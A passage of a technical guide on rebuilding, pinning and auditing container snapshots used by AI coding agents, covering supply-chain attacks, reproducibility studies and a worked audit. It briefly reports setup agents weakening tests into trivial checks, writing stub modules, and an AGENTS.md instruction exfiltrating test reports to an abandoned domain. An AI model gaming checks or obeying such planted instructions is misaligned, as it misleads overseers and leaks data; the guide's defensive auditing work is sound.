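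The team should block new starts as soon as it suspects a snapshot, without waiting for the full list. Removing a tag leaves any cached copies usable, and Docker reports that Trivy's attackers pointed the `latest` tag at malicious contents again within hours of the first cleanup. The program that starts clones should therefore refuse the affected digests, and the team should stop the clones already running. It also has to check for automatic fallbacks, such as Cursor's fallback to the last successful build, which could keep the compromised snapshot in use.

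The replacement should start from a point before the malicious code could have entered. For xz-utils, an image made a week before the public discovery could already contain the backdoor. LiteLLM gave users better evidence than a date by comparing its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code in Git, scanning them for signs of the attack and publishing their checksums. The build should also start from a clean base instead of updating the previous snapshot.

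Rebuilding the image doesn't make stolen credentials safe again. Datadog Security Labs advises treating every machine or build job that installed the malicious LiteLLM releases as having exposed all its credentials. For a snapshot, those are the credentials available during the build and any that the clones received later. If a container could control the host's Docker service, Docker advises treating the whole host as compromised. The team should also check what the clones published, since the attack on LiteLLM began with a stolen credential.

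The order of these steps matters. After an earlier breach, Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials over several days instead of revoking them all at once. They think the attacker may have used a still-valid old credential to steal the new ones, then carried out the attack of 19 March. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, says the malicious images of 22 March confirm that the attacker had regained access after the first containment. Docker recommends revoking every exposed credential before issuing replacements. With a compromised snapshot, the team also has to stop the clones first, or the malware can steal the new keys as soon as they arrive.

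## Rebuilding an environment from its recipe

When a team retires a compromised snapshot, it has to build the environment again, perhaps a year after somebody first set it up. By then the same Dockerfile may install different software or fail to build. Suppose the Python web project from the opening example has this recipe:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y libpq5
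RUN pip install flask psycopg
COPY . /app
```

The first line chooses a Debian system with Python. The second installs a library for connecting to the PostgreSQL database, the third installs the web framework Flask and a database driver, and the last copies in the project. The first three lines use whatever versions the software's publishers offer on the day of the build.

### Pinning the recipe line by line

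The tag `python:3.12-slim` moves whenever its publisher releases a new build, which may contain a newer Python or even a newer Debian. A digest fixes the contents:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest>
```

The base image's digest should be the one for a single kind of processor, not the one for the whole list of images behind the tag. The team should also store a copy of the base image, because registries delete old ones. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) looked for 3,620 images that automated builds had uploaded in 2023 and could no longer get 2,079 of them.

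In the second line, `apt-get update` fetches Debian's current package list. Asking for an exact version of `libpq5` works only for a while, because Debian's ordinary servers drop a version after replacing it. Debian also keeps dated copies of its whole archive, and the recipe can switch to one of these by replacing the file that lists package sources:

```
COPY snapshot.sources /etc/apt/sources.list.d/debian.sources
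RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends libpq5 \
    && rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/* /var/log/* /var/cache/ldconfig/aux-cache
```

The `rm` command deletes package lists, logs and a cache that can differ between builds, before Docker saves the layer.

The third line gives no versions for Flask or the driver, and it doesn't mention the packages that those two depend on. A lock file lists every package, direct or indirect, with its exact version and a hash of its contents:

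```
COPY requirements.lock .
RUN pip download --no-cache-dir --only-binary=:all: --require-hashes \
    -r requirements.lock -d /wheels
RUN --network=none pip install --no-cache-dir --no-compile --no-index \
    --find-links=/wheels -r requirements.lock
```

The Python installer pip rejects any download whose hash doesn't match the one in the lock file. It then installs the packages with the network off, so nothing can fetch a file that the lock file doesn't list. The option `--only-binary` restricts pip to ready-built packages, because compiling packages during the build could give different results on different machines, for example if the compiler optimises for the processor it runs on. With `--no-compile`, pip doesn't write the compiled `.pyc` files, which normally contain timestamps.

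The last line of the recipe can stay as it is, but the copied files carry the time at which somebody downloaded the project. The build command can fix that:

```
docker buildx build --build-arg SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --format=%ct) \
    --output type=image,name=shop,rewrite-timestamp=true .
```

Many build tools use the date in `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` instead of the current time. Here, it is the date of the project's last commit. The `rewrite-timestamp` option applies that date to any newer files in the layers. Timestamps cause problems in packages too. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites a study of several package registries in which dates inside archives were the main reason for mismatched rebuilds on PyPI.

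These changes remove the most common differences but can't guarantee an identical image. For example, a tool that packs files in whatever order the disk lists them can produce a different archive from the same files. Rebuilding also depends on Debian's and PyPI's servers, unless the team keeps the downloaded packages.

In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) made similar changes to a small Flask recipe, and two builds then had the same digest. But the recipe pinned only Flask, so a new release of any Flask dependency could change the next build.

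### How often recipes rebuild

Solarin tried to build one Dockerfile from each of 2,000 GitHub projects, twice in a row on the same system. The projects had at least five stars, a rough sign of popularity, and had changed a Dockerfile in 2024. To measure change over time, Malka and colleagues took 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub's build service between July and October 2023 and repeated them with the original settings less than two years later.

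The same researchers had already tested Nix, a package manager whose recipes declare every input. Nix runs each build in a sandbox that blocks access to undeclared files. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt packages from 17 past versions of Nix's main collection.

| Study | Sample | Time between builds | Built | Identical bit for bit |
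|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solarin | 2,000 projects with Dockerfiles | Two consecutive builds | 56.1% | 2.7% of those that built; 21.3% after timestamp fixes |
| Malka and colleagues, Docker | 5,298 builds from 2023 | Under two years | 72% | None |
| Malka and colleagues, Nix | 709,816 package builds from 2017–2023 | One to seven years | Over 99% | 69–91%, apart from a drop in 2020 |

The two Docker studies have different build rates partly because they started from different samples. Every build in the 2023 sample had worked before. Solarin's failures include projects that the software couldn't download and builds that timed out.

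A rebuilt image can be useful without being identical to the original, so Malka and colleagues also compared the installed packages. They could do this for 1,096 pairs of old and new images. Only 70 pairs had the same version of every package, and 573 had the same packages if versions were ignored. In half the pairs, at least 22.6% of packages had changed version. Most of these changes were small, and the median share of packages that moved to a new major version was 1%. But a small update can change a benchmark score, so a rebuilt image that passes its tests may still be a poor substitute for the original.

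Solarin's consecutive builds left little time for packages to change, yet 78.7% of the images that built still differed after the timestamp fixes. Solarin examined 954 comparison reports and found differences in timestamps and other file metadata in all of them, file order or formatting in 78.1%, system logs in 43.3%, caches and databases in 36.8%, and compiled files in 20.0%. Most of these differences wouldn't affect an agent, but a developer looking for one that would, such as an altered program, has to sort through hundreds of changed logs and cache files.

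Even an official recipe may not reproduce the published image exactly. When Solarin rebuilt Docker's official image for the programming language Go, two of its five layers differed from the published ones, though the layer containing Go itself matched.

Malka and colleagues also checked whether following common advice, such as specifying package versions, leads to better rebuilds. The effect was statistically significant but small. The rules they tested explained about 5% of the variation in whether an image rebuilt and 12% of the variation in exact package versions. Their rule for base images accepts an ordinary version tag, which can later point to a different image, so these results don't test the pinned recipe above. They also rebuilt 121 of Docker's official recipes, which experts maintain, and 88% still worked. Missing base images accounted for only 43 of the 1,462 failures in the main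 sample.

### What Nix does differently

Nix names each package's output directory after a hash of its inputs, so changing a compiler or a library produces a new directory instead of altering the old one. A developer can also use Nix to build an ordinary container image.

Fixed inputs still don't guarantee identical output. Of the mismatched Nix packages that Malka and colleagues analysed, 14.8% contained the build date. Others contained a random build ID or environment variables, including one that gives the build machine's number of processor cores. Four such causes together explained 19.7% of the mismatches, so most remain unexplained.

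A change to a single tool can also affect thousands of packages. In June 2020, the share of Python packages that rebuilt identically fell to 6% because an update to pip had changed how it compiled Python files. The share recovered after a fix and reached 98% by April 2023.

The Nix results count packages, so they aren't directly comparable with the Docker results, where one mismatched package is enough to change the digest of a whole image. The researchers also took each package's source code and dependencies from the Nix project's store of past files, so a build couldn't fail because an original server had gone offline. A later paper, *Nix* (2026), argues that building everything from scratch would make little difference, because Nix can recreate 99.99% of its build environments. But that doesn't establish that the original servers still offer every source file, which Malka and colleagues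 left open. Their result is good evidence for Nix combined with an archive of its inputs, and any team that wants similar results should keep such an archive.

### Recovering a recipe from an agent's work

A setup agent usually reaches a working environment by trial and error, so its successful steps have to be turned into a recipe. RepoLaunch and Repo2Run build the recipe from the image's layers or the command history. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the recipe in blocks as the agent works.

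Each block contains the commands for one stage, such as installing system packages, the programming language, the project's dependencies or the test tools. HerAgent runs a block, checks the result and commits the container. If the block fails, the agent tries repairs in the running container. When one works, HerAgent adds it to the block's script, returns to the previous checkpoint and runs the whole block again. It accepts the repair only if this second run succeeds. After the last block, it replays the full sequence in a clean container.

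The blocks help when a mistake shows up late. While setting up DataHub, a data catalogue, an agent installed version 17 of Node.js. Several commands later, the project's web interface failed to start because it needed an old hashing method that version 17 no longer supported. Undoing the last command would have left the wrong version in place, and starting again would have discarded the system packages. HerAgent can return to the checkpoint before the block that installed Node.js and keep the earlier work.

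Li and colleagues tested a setup agent on 54 projects from SetupBench, a benchmark for such agents, with and without adding its repairs to the setup script. When the agent repaired only the running container, 36 projects passed all its own checks, but only 20 of these setups worked when replayed in a clean container, and 14 passed the benchmark's test. When the repairs were also added to the script, 52 projects passed the agent's checks, all 52 replayed, and 49 passed the benchmark's test. Without the added repairs, many committed containers would have looked fine even though their recipes were incomplete.

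The comparison with other systems is harder to interpret. When both used GPT-4.1, HerAgent set up 70.4% of the SetupBench projects and the coding agent OpenHands set up 46.3%. HerAgent's figure counts a project if any of three attempts succeeded. Taken separately, those attempts succeeded on 48.1%, 63.0% and 64.8% of projects. Li and colleagues don't say how many attempts OpenHands had. On Repo2Run's 420 projects, where both systems had three attempts, HerAgent's lead was only 87.1% to 86.0%.

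The clean replay also happens soon after the original setup, when the package servers still offer much the same files. It shows that the script contains the necessary commands but doesn't test whether they will work next year. HerAgent starts from the tag `ubuntu:24.04`, which can later point to a different image, and a typical block may install whatever version is current. A team would still have to pin the image and package versions in the recovered recipe.

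### A recipe that explains itself

*BootstrapAgent* puts its recipe in a directory named `.bootstrap` inside the project. The directory contains a setup script, diagnostic checks, notes on past failures and a command that tests the result. It also records where each command came from, such as the project's README or its automated build settings. A maintainer who wonders why the script installs an old compiler can look up the reason.

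The system tries repairs in a running container to save time, then requires the finished scripts to pass in a fresh one. It succeeded on 197 of 212 projects, compared with 179 for an earlier version of HerAgent. It also compares each repair with the original plan, because an agent can make a failing setup pass by replacing a real test with a trivial one, such as printing a version number. It found weakened tests in 11 projects this way.

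Fu, Liu and colleagues, who built the system, then gave the directories to Claude Code and asked it to set up the same projects. Median setup time fell from 346 to 250 seconds, and median total token use, a measure of how much text the model processed, fell from about 711,000 to 419,000. The savings reported in the paper's abstract are smaller, at 22.3% for time and 25.9% for tokens. Generating a directory took a median of 24.6 minutes, so doing so is worthwhile only if many agents use the result. The directory also becomes misleading if the project changes and nobody updates it.

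Recording the reason for a package can prevent mistakes during setup as well. Python code that contains `import docx` needs a package named `python-docx`, but there is also a package named `docx`. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026) show Repo2Run installing `docx` by mistake after losing track of the project's own package list. Their system, Graph2Env, links each import to its package in a graph and generates the build script from that graph. It built environments for 81.0% of 200 Python projects, compared with 71.5% for Claude Code.

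### What a frozen image still downloads

Keeping the original image avoids all these differences between builds, but the software inside may still fetch data or code whenever it runs. In *Uncontained Danger*, Tsoukaladelis, Perdisci and Nikiforakis started 173,683 images from Docker Hub and recorded each one's network traffic for two minutes. Of these images, 13.4% contacted the internet and 5.9% looked up a public domain name. The most common destination was npm's package registry.

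Many images need particular settings to start properly, so the true share is probably higher. The researchers had a language model suggest settings for images that had documentation. With those settings, 572 images that had previously made no domain lookups made them, but other images stopped working because the suggestions were wrong.

In the first run, 82 images looked up domains that anybody could register. Some had expired, and others were placeholder names that the publisher expected users to change. The researchers registered four such domains, which three of the images contacted. Over two months, 311 computers connected to them, not counting web crawlers the researchers could identify. An attacker who owned the domains could have sent replies to those computers, and users could not have detected this by checking the image's digest.

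A developer can look for network dependencies by starting the snapshot with the network off and seeing what fails. If a program needs a remote file, the recipe can download a fixed version during the build and check its hash. A live service is harder to preserve, and the best substitute may be a recording of its replies.

### Keeping the image and the recipe

The frozen image is the better choice for rerunning a published benchmark, partly because it still contains packages that their authors have deleted. More than a quarter of the 2023 Docker builds stopped working within two years, and the rest nearly always had some different package versions.

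A frozen image is less suitable for daily work because it never receives security fixes. Rebuilding lets the team install them and also reveals changes nobody wrote down, such as a repair an agent made only in the running container. Malka and colleagues add that images use a lot of storage, usually work on only one kind of processor and are difficult to inspect.

A pinned recipe can be as out of date as a frozen image. *NICE* (2026) describes 56 Nix recipes that deliberately recreate software with known vulnerabilities for others to study. A developer who pins every package and then forgets about the project creates the same kind of environment by accident. This partly explains why the advice Malka and colleagues collected from 60 papers and guides is contradictory, with some sources recommending a fixed digest and others a tag that receives updates.

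The team can get updates and keep its environment stable if it changes the pins deliberately. A program can propose newer versions each week, and a developer can review the changed lock file and run the tests before accepting the update. The delay also gives registries time to withdraw malicious releases, such as those of LiteLLM.

A sensible routine is to keep the image, the recipe and the downloaded packages, and to rebuild twice a month, first with the existing pins and then with updated ones. If the first rebuild fails, the recipe is incomplete or something it depends on is no longer available, but the team can keep using the old image while it investigates. Package versions are supposed to change in the second rebuild, so the team mainly needs to check whether the project's tests still pass.

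If the first rebuild succeeds, the team should compare it with the saved image, first by package lists and then by file contents. The tool diffoscope can unpack archives and show where two files differ. A Python module that exists only in the saved image should be checked, because a setup agent may have written it as a stub. Changed logs and caches are usually harmless, and deleting them in the recipe makes the next comparison shorter.

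If many people use an image, it is worth eliminating every difference that the comparison finds. *Kettle* (2026) points out that the hash of a Nix recipe doesn't prove that the build machine followed it honestly. If a second, independent machine produces the same bits, an attacker would have had to compromise both machines or something they share. They share the lock file, for example, so if it names a malicious release and gives that release's correct hash, both machines will install it.

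## Auditing a snapshot before reuse

A rebuilt image can match the original exactly and still contain a working key, a malicious release or an outdated instruction. Suppose a company wants to start 5,000 bug-fixing runs on its online shop from an image tagged `shop-agent:stable`. A setup agent prepared the environment eight months ago and wrote a recipe with a lock file. A developer then made more changes in the container, committed it, and saved a memory snapshot of a virtual machine running the shop. An auditor who took no part in this work has to approve, repair or reject the snapshot.

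The auditor works on a machine that holds no production credentials and reads the image's files before starting a container from it. Her scanners could also be compromised. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the add-on that runs the Trivy scanner in GitHub's build service. The tags then pointed to code that stole credentials before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The auditor therefore selects each scanner by its digest rather than by tag, downloads its vulnerability data and disconnects the machine before scanning.

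### Checking the digest and provenance

The tag points to two images, one for Intel processors and one for ARM. The runs will use Intel machines, so the auditor records that image's digest, copies the image to a quarantine registry and blocks the ARM version. The digest doesn't cover the memory snapshot, so she hashes that separately. The digest and the hash let her confirm that later runs receive the files she audited, but they don't show whether the files are safe.

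The registry also holds a signed statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists the digests of the files it covers; a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim; and a predicate, which contains the claim. A statement applies to a file only if the digests match, regardless of the file's name. If a statement lists digests from several algorithms, one match is enough, so the auditor accepts only SHA-256 to prevent an attacker from exploiting a weaker algorithm.

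The digest in the statement belongs to the Python base image. The statement doesn't cover the layer the developer committed, so the auditor can't approve the image on this evidence. She checks the recipe next because it may explain that layer.

The statement about the base image contains the image's provenance. SLSA, a specification for supply-chain security, grades provenance by how well it resists forgery and tampering. SLSA's *Tracks* lists version 1.2 as current, and its *Build* defines four levels.

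| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the software was built, signed or unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted service that generates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hosted service that also isolates builds and keeps signing secrets away from them | Against tampering during the build |

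The committed image is at L0. But even signed provenance can accompany malware. SLSA (2026) describes an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages. In May 2026, attackers proposed a change to the project, and an automated workflow ran their code with the project's permissions. The code altered a cache of downloaded packages. When the official release workflow restored that cache, the attackers' code took an identity token from memory and published 84 malicious package files with valid provenance.

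The provenance correctly named the project, workflow and build service. It met L2, which doesn't require a service to isolate builds from each other. An L3 service would have blocked the altered cache, but no build level establishes that the source code is harmless.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, can show who signed a statement. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a signing key. Sigstore records the certificate and the signature in public logs. Sigstore's *Security model* requires verifiers to reject certificates missing from the log, so account owners can check the log for signatures they didn't make.

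A valid signature proves that someone used a certain account to sign certain bits at a certain time. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, it doesn't prove that the person should have had access to the account, or that the software is "good". The auditor also needs a list of the accounts allowed to sign each image. Without one, an attacker could sign malware with an ordinary account and pass the check.

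### Listing the installed software

The auditor rebuilds the image from its recipe, with the existing pins, on the company's hosted build service. She first compares the software bills of materials (SBOMs) for the two images. An SBOM is a machine-readable inventory of software components, usually in the SPDX or CycloneDX format. It can identify each component by type, name and version, for example as `pkg:npm/angular/animation@12.0.0`. If somebody later reports a malicious version, the company can search its SBOMs for it.

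An SBOM shows only which components a tool found. In *ORCA*, Bufalino, Blaise and Secci (2025) tested six inventory tools on variants of one Python image. Trivy reported 441 packages and 1,164 known vulnerabilities in the ordinary image. After the researchers deleted Debian's package database but left the software in place, Trivy reported only 11 packages and 6 vulnerabilities. None of the six tools detected software that the researchers had downloaded without a package manager. The researchers found signs of such downloads in 187 of 600 popular images.

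Their own tool, ORCA, finds these downloads by searching the image's build history for web addresses. This search would be little help with `shop-agent`, because a committed container's history can omit those addresses.

Inventories can also contain wrong details. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared SBOM tools on Python projects with known contents. The tool gh-sbom gave the correct version for 66.6% of packages, and most others did much worse. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) found that a vulnerability scanner can miss flaws when it reads an inventory made by a different tool. The auditor therefore uses the same tool for both inventories and runs the vulnerability scanners directly on the images.

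The auditor uses two vulnerability scanners with different databases, as Kapelinski and colleagues recommend. When they ran three scanners on their Docker Hub images, only 2.7% of the distinct vulnerabilities appeared in all three sets of results, and no scanner reported more than 66.9% of the combined total. That total wasn't verified, so some of the vulnerabilities a scanner missed may have been false alarms. Trivy also failed on about one image in five, mostly because parallel scans competed for its cache. The auditor therefore checks that each scan finished before she accepts an empty result.

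### Accounting for every difference

The inventories show that the two images contain different versions of the database driver. The auditor then compares the images file by file with diffoci, a tool that Solarin also used, and finds 1,962 differences.

| Files | What they are | Decision |
|---:|---|---|
| 1,912 | Logs, caches and compiled Python files | Leave them out of the new image |
| 41 | A newer database driver that the developer installed by hand | Put the newer version in the lock file |
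| 6 | A stub for the shipping company's library | Get the real package and add it to the recipe |
| 1 | `labelgen`, a program downloaded without a package manager | Check it against the publisher's hash and add the download to the recipe |
| 2 | The developer's npm and Git settings, one with a working key | Remove both and revoke the key |

Compiled Python files matter in an audit because Python can run a compiled file instead of the source file beside it, so an attacker could alter only the compiled copy. Deleting the compiled files is safer than trying to judge whether they were altered, because Python can recreate them from the source.

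Besides logs and caches, Solarin found random data in 9.4% of the comparison reports and found application-specific files, such as generated reports and downloaded models, in 13.0%. The auditor builds the recipe twice to find files that differ every time, then inspects those files by hand, because an attacker could hide malware in files on an ignore list.

She corrects the recipe and builds a new image rather than repairing the committed one, because a repair would leave in any difference she had misjudged. The new image gets its own digest and provenance. The old one stays in quarantine while the company finds out who has used it. She now audits the new image for approval and the old one only to learn what it may have exposed.

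### Searching layers and memory for secrets

The auditor scans the configuration and every layer of both images. She finds nine matches in the new image, all checksums or example keys, and records why she dismissed each one.

Even if a scan had found no keys, the image could still have contained some. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys that fitted the rules of three scanners and put them in different kinds of source text. Mishra's own scanner detected at least 99.76% of the keys in ten kinds of text, but only 52.33% of keys that ended in a hyphen. Few real keys end in a hyphen, and in one common format the fault would affect about one key in 64.

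Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, could miss six of the nine key types it recognised, depending on which character came after the key. TruffleHog didn't have this weakness but covered the fewest key types. The auditor therefore puts fake keys in a copy of the image, using the company's own key formats and settings files, and checks that her scanner finds them.

The auditor searches the memory snapshot separately, in the same way as the malware in Trivy's add-on searched memory on GitHub's build machines. The malware copied the memory of the program that runs each job and looked for the text format in which the program stores secrets. The auditor looks for the company's key formats and finds the shop's database password. She asks the database's owner to change the password and deletes the snapshot.

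Even if the search had found no keys, the memory snapshot could still have contained some, because programs can keep keys in compressed form or as bytes without a recognisable format. The company will have to make a new snapshot from the approved image before anyone logs in or loads a real key.

### Accounts, scheduled tasks and instructions

Next, the auditor looks for anything that could run or change the agent's behaviour without the agent's user asking for it. She lists:

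- user accounts, SSH keys that permit logins and programs that run with administrator rights
- scheduled tasks and background services
- Git hooks, shell start-up files and Python's `.pth` files
- the agent's hooks, tool servers, memories and instruction files

The auditor checks home directories as well as system directories. On developers' computers, a malicious version of Trivy installed a background service in the user's `.config/systemd/user` directory, and the service waited five minutes before contacting the attackers' server.

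The scanner Dockle checks accounts and permissions against the recommendations in the Center for Internet Security's Docker Benchmark. Kapelinski and colleagues cite research that links such checks to SP 800-190, the container-security guide from the US standards agency NIST. In their own scans, 98.0% of images failed at least one check, so the auditor has to consider what each failure means. In 79.1% of images, the software ran as the administrator because nobody had created an ordinary user, and 9.2% had an account with an empty password. The new `shop-agent` image lacks an ordinary user, so the auditor adds one to the recipe, but she would not approve an image with an empty password.

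Dockle doesn't assess instructions to agents, so the auditor reads them. The project's `AGENTS.md` file contains an instruction to send test reports to a web domain that the company gave up last year and somebody else could now own. The comparison didn't reveal this because the recipe copies the file into every build. She deletes the instruction from the project, rebuilds the image and repeats the automated scans on the new digest.

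### Running the shop without a network

The auditor starts a fresh clone with the network off and records any connection it attempts. She confirms that the test files match those in the project's repository, then runs all 415 tests. Three fail because they call a payment company's test service, and the other 412 pass.

The project's tests use a fake version of the shipping library, so they would pass even if the real library were a stub. She therefore starts the database, places an order and prints a shipping label with the real library, then compares the label with one from the live shop. She also reintroduces an old bug and checks that the right test fails. Some of the planned runs will use bugs that developers have already fixed, so she confirms that the later commits are missing from the Git history.

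The clone passes these checks, but its approval does not cover payments. The checks could still miss malware that waits several days before running or runs only when it has a network connection.

She discards the clone because the tests left files in it. The company then starts the shop in another fresh clone with placeholder credentials and saves a new memory snapshot. Before approving the snapshot, she searches it for secrets and starts two clones from it to check that they don't share random numbers or identities.

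### Signing the result

The auditor records her decision in an in-toto statement and signs it through Sigstore. In outline, it contains:

```
subject:        <image digest>, <memory snapshot hash>
predicate type: snapshot audit
predicate:
  use:          fixing bugs in the shop, internal code only
  checks:       rebuild comparison, secret search,
                account and instruction review,
                412 offline tests, two-clone test
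  not covered:  payments, ARM image
  audited:      14 January 2027
  expires:      13 February 2027
```

SLSA describes a similar record, in which a trusted verifier combines several claims into one summary and signs it. Others can rely on the summary without repeating all the checks.

Sigstore won't enforce the audit's expiry date. Its certificates expire soon after signing, but a verifier can still accept the signature later because the log shows the signer used the certificate while it was valid. The program that starts clones therefore has to check the audit's expiry date and refuse the snapshot after that date. It also needs a list of digests the company has withdrawn early.

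The auditor's 30 days are a judgement, based on how long the runs should take and how often the software's publishers release security fixes.

The next table covers the main kinds of carried-over state, including some that the audit of `shop-agent` didn't encounter.

| Carried-over state | Check | Blind spot | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Scan configuration, layers and memory | Unfamiliar formats | Revoke them and rebuild |
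| Logged-in sessions | Look for cookies and tokens, then open known sites in a test clone | Sites nobody thought to try | End the session at the service and rebuild |
| Benchmark answers | Look for the fix in files and Git history | A reworded fix | Remove it and repeat affected evaluations |
| Random-number state and identities | Compare two clones | Faults that depend on timing | Add a reset at start-up and test again |
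| Old approvals and test results | Compare them with current records and file digests | Approvals mentioned only in a conversation | Discard them and ask again |
| Stubs | Compare installed files with the publisher's | A dependency with no trusted copy | Get the real package or report it missing |
| Malicious code | Check for known bad files and compare with a rebuild | New malware present in both images | Block new starts, stop clones and recall the snapshot |
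| Hooks, tasks and agent instructions | Compare them with reviewed copies | Harmful text that a reviewer misses | Restore the reviewed copy and rebuild |

### Rules for publishing and reuse

Only the build service should be able to publish approved images, and only from a recipe that a second person has reviewed. Developers and setup agents can propose changes to the recipe. The program that starts clones should accept a snapshot only if an unexpired statement from a named auditor covers both the snapshot's digest and its intended use.

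Snapshots for different trust levels should be separate. In *17,600 Actions*, Docker's president describes running research agents, which can browse the open internet, from an image without compilers or a package manager. His coding agent has those tools but can reach only a list of approved services. A single image for both jobs would give the research agents software that they don't need and that an attacker could use.

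Developers should give a clone credentials only after it starts, preferably through a proxy that keeps the real keys outside the clone. Each clone should receive only the access its task requires. If developers save a clone after it has received a key, they should treat the result as a new, unaudited snapshot.

Nobody should approve an environment for trusted use after untrusted work has run in it. Untrusted work includes code from outside contributors and tasks in which an agent has read web pages or bug reports from strangers. TanStack's release workflow broke this rule when it restored a cache that an outsider's code had altered.

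A setup agent usually searches the web and runs installation scripts from many publishers, so its container is also unsuitable. The team can keep the recipe and discard the container, because a 40-line recipe is much easier to review than thousands of installed files. Rebuilding the container from the recipe will run some of the same installation scripts, but without whatever else the agent did during setup.

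Some events should trigger a new audit before the expiry date:

- a change to the recipe, base image or restore software
- a report of a malicious or seriously vulnerable component in the inventory
- a compromise of the build service, a scanner or an auditor's account
- a plan to use the snapshot for different work or give it more access
- an unexplained connection or file change in a clone

### What an audit costs

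The automated scans are quick. Kapelinski and colleagues' six scanners together took a median of 117 seconds per image, and ORCA averaged about 45 seconds. Reviewing the results takes longer. TruffleHog reported a median of 13 possible secrets per image, which a person can check quickly, but it reported 19,856 for one image.

Suppose the first audit of `shop-agent` takes two working days and a rebuild takes 15 minutes. Rebuilding before each of the 5,000 runs would use 1,250 hours of machine time, so the audit is worthwhile. A small team planning 20 runs could rebuild before each one in five hours of unattended machine time and would not need to keep a snapshot.

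Even a small team should pin the recipe, start from a clean base, scan the result for secrets, read the agent's instructions and run its most important tests with the network off. If the team saves an image to avoid repeated builds, it can delete the image after a week and build another, which takes far less work than finding out what happened in a container saved eight months ago.

A team that has to rerun a published benchmark on the original image can audit that image and run it without credentials or network access. If a package survives only in an old snapshot and has no trusted checksum or source code, the team has to review the package itself or do without it.
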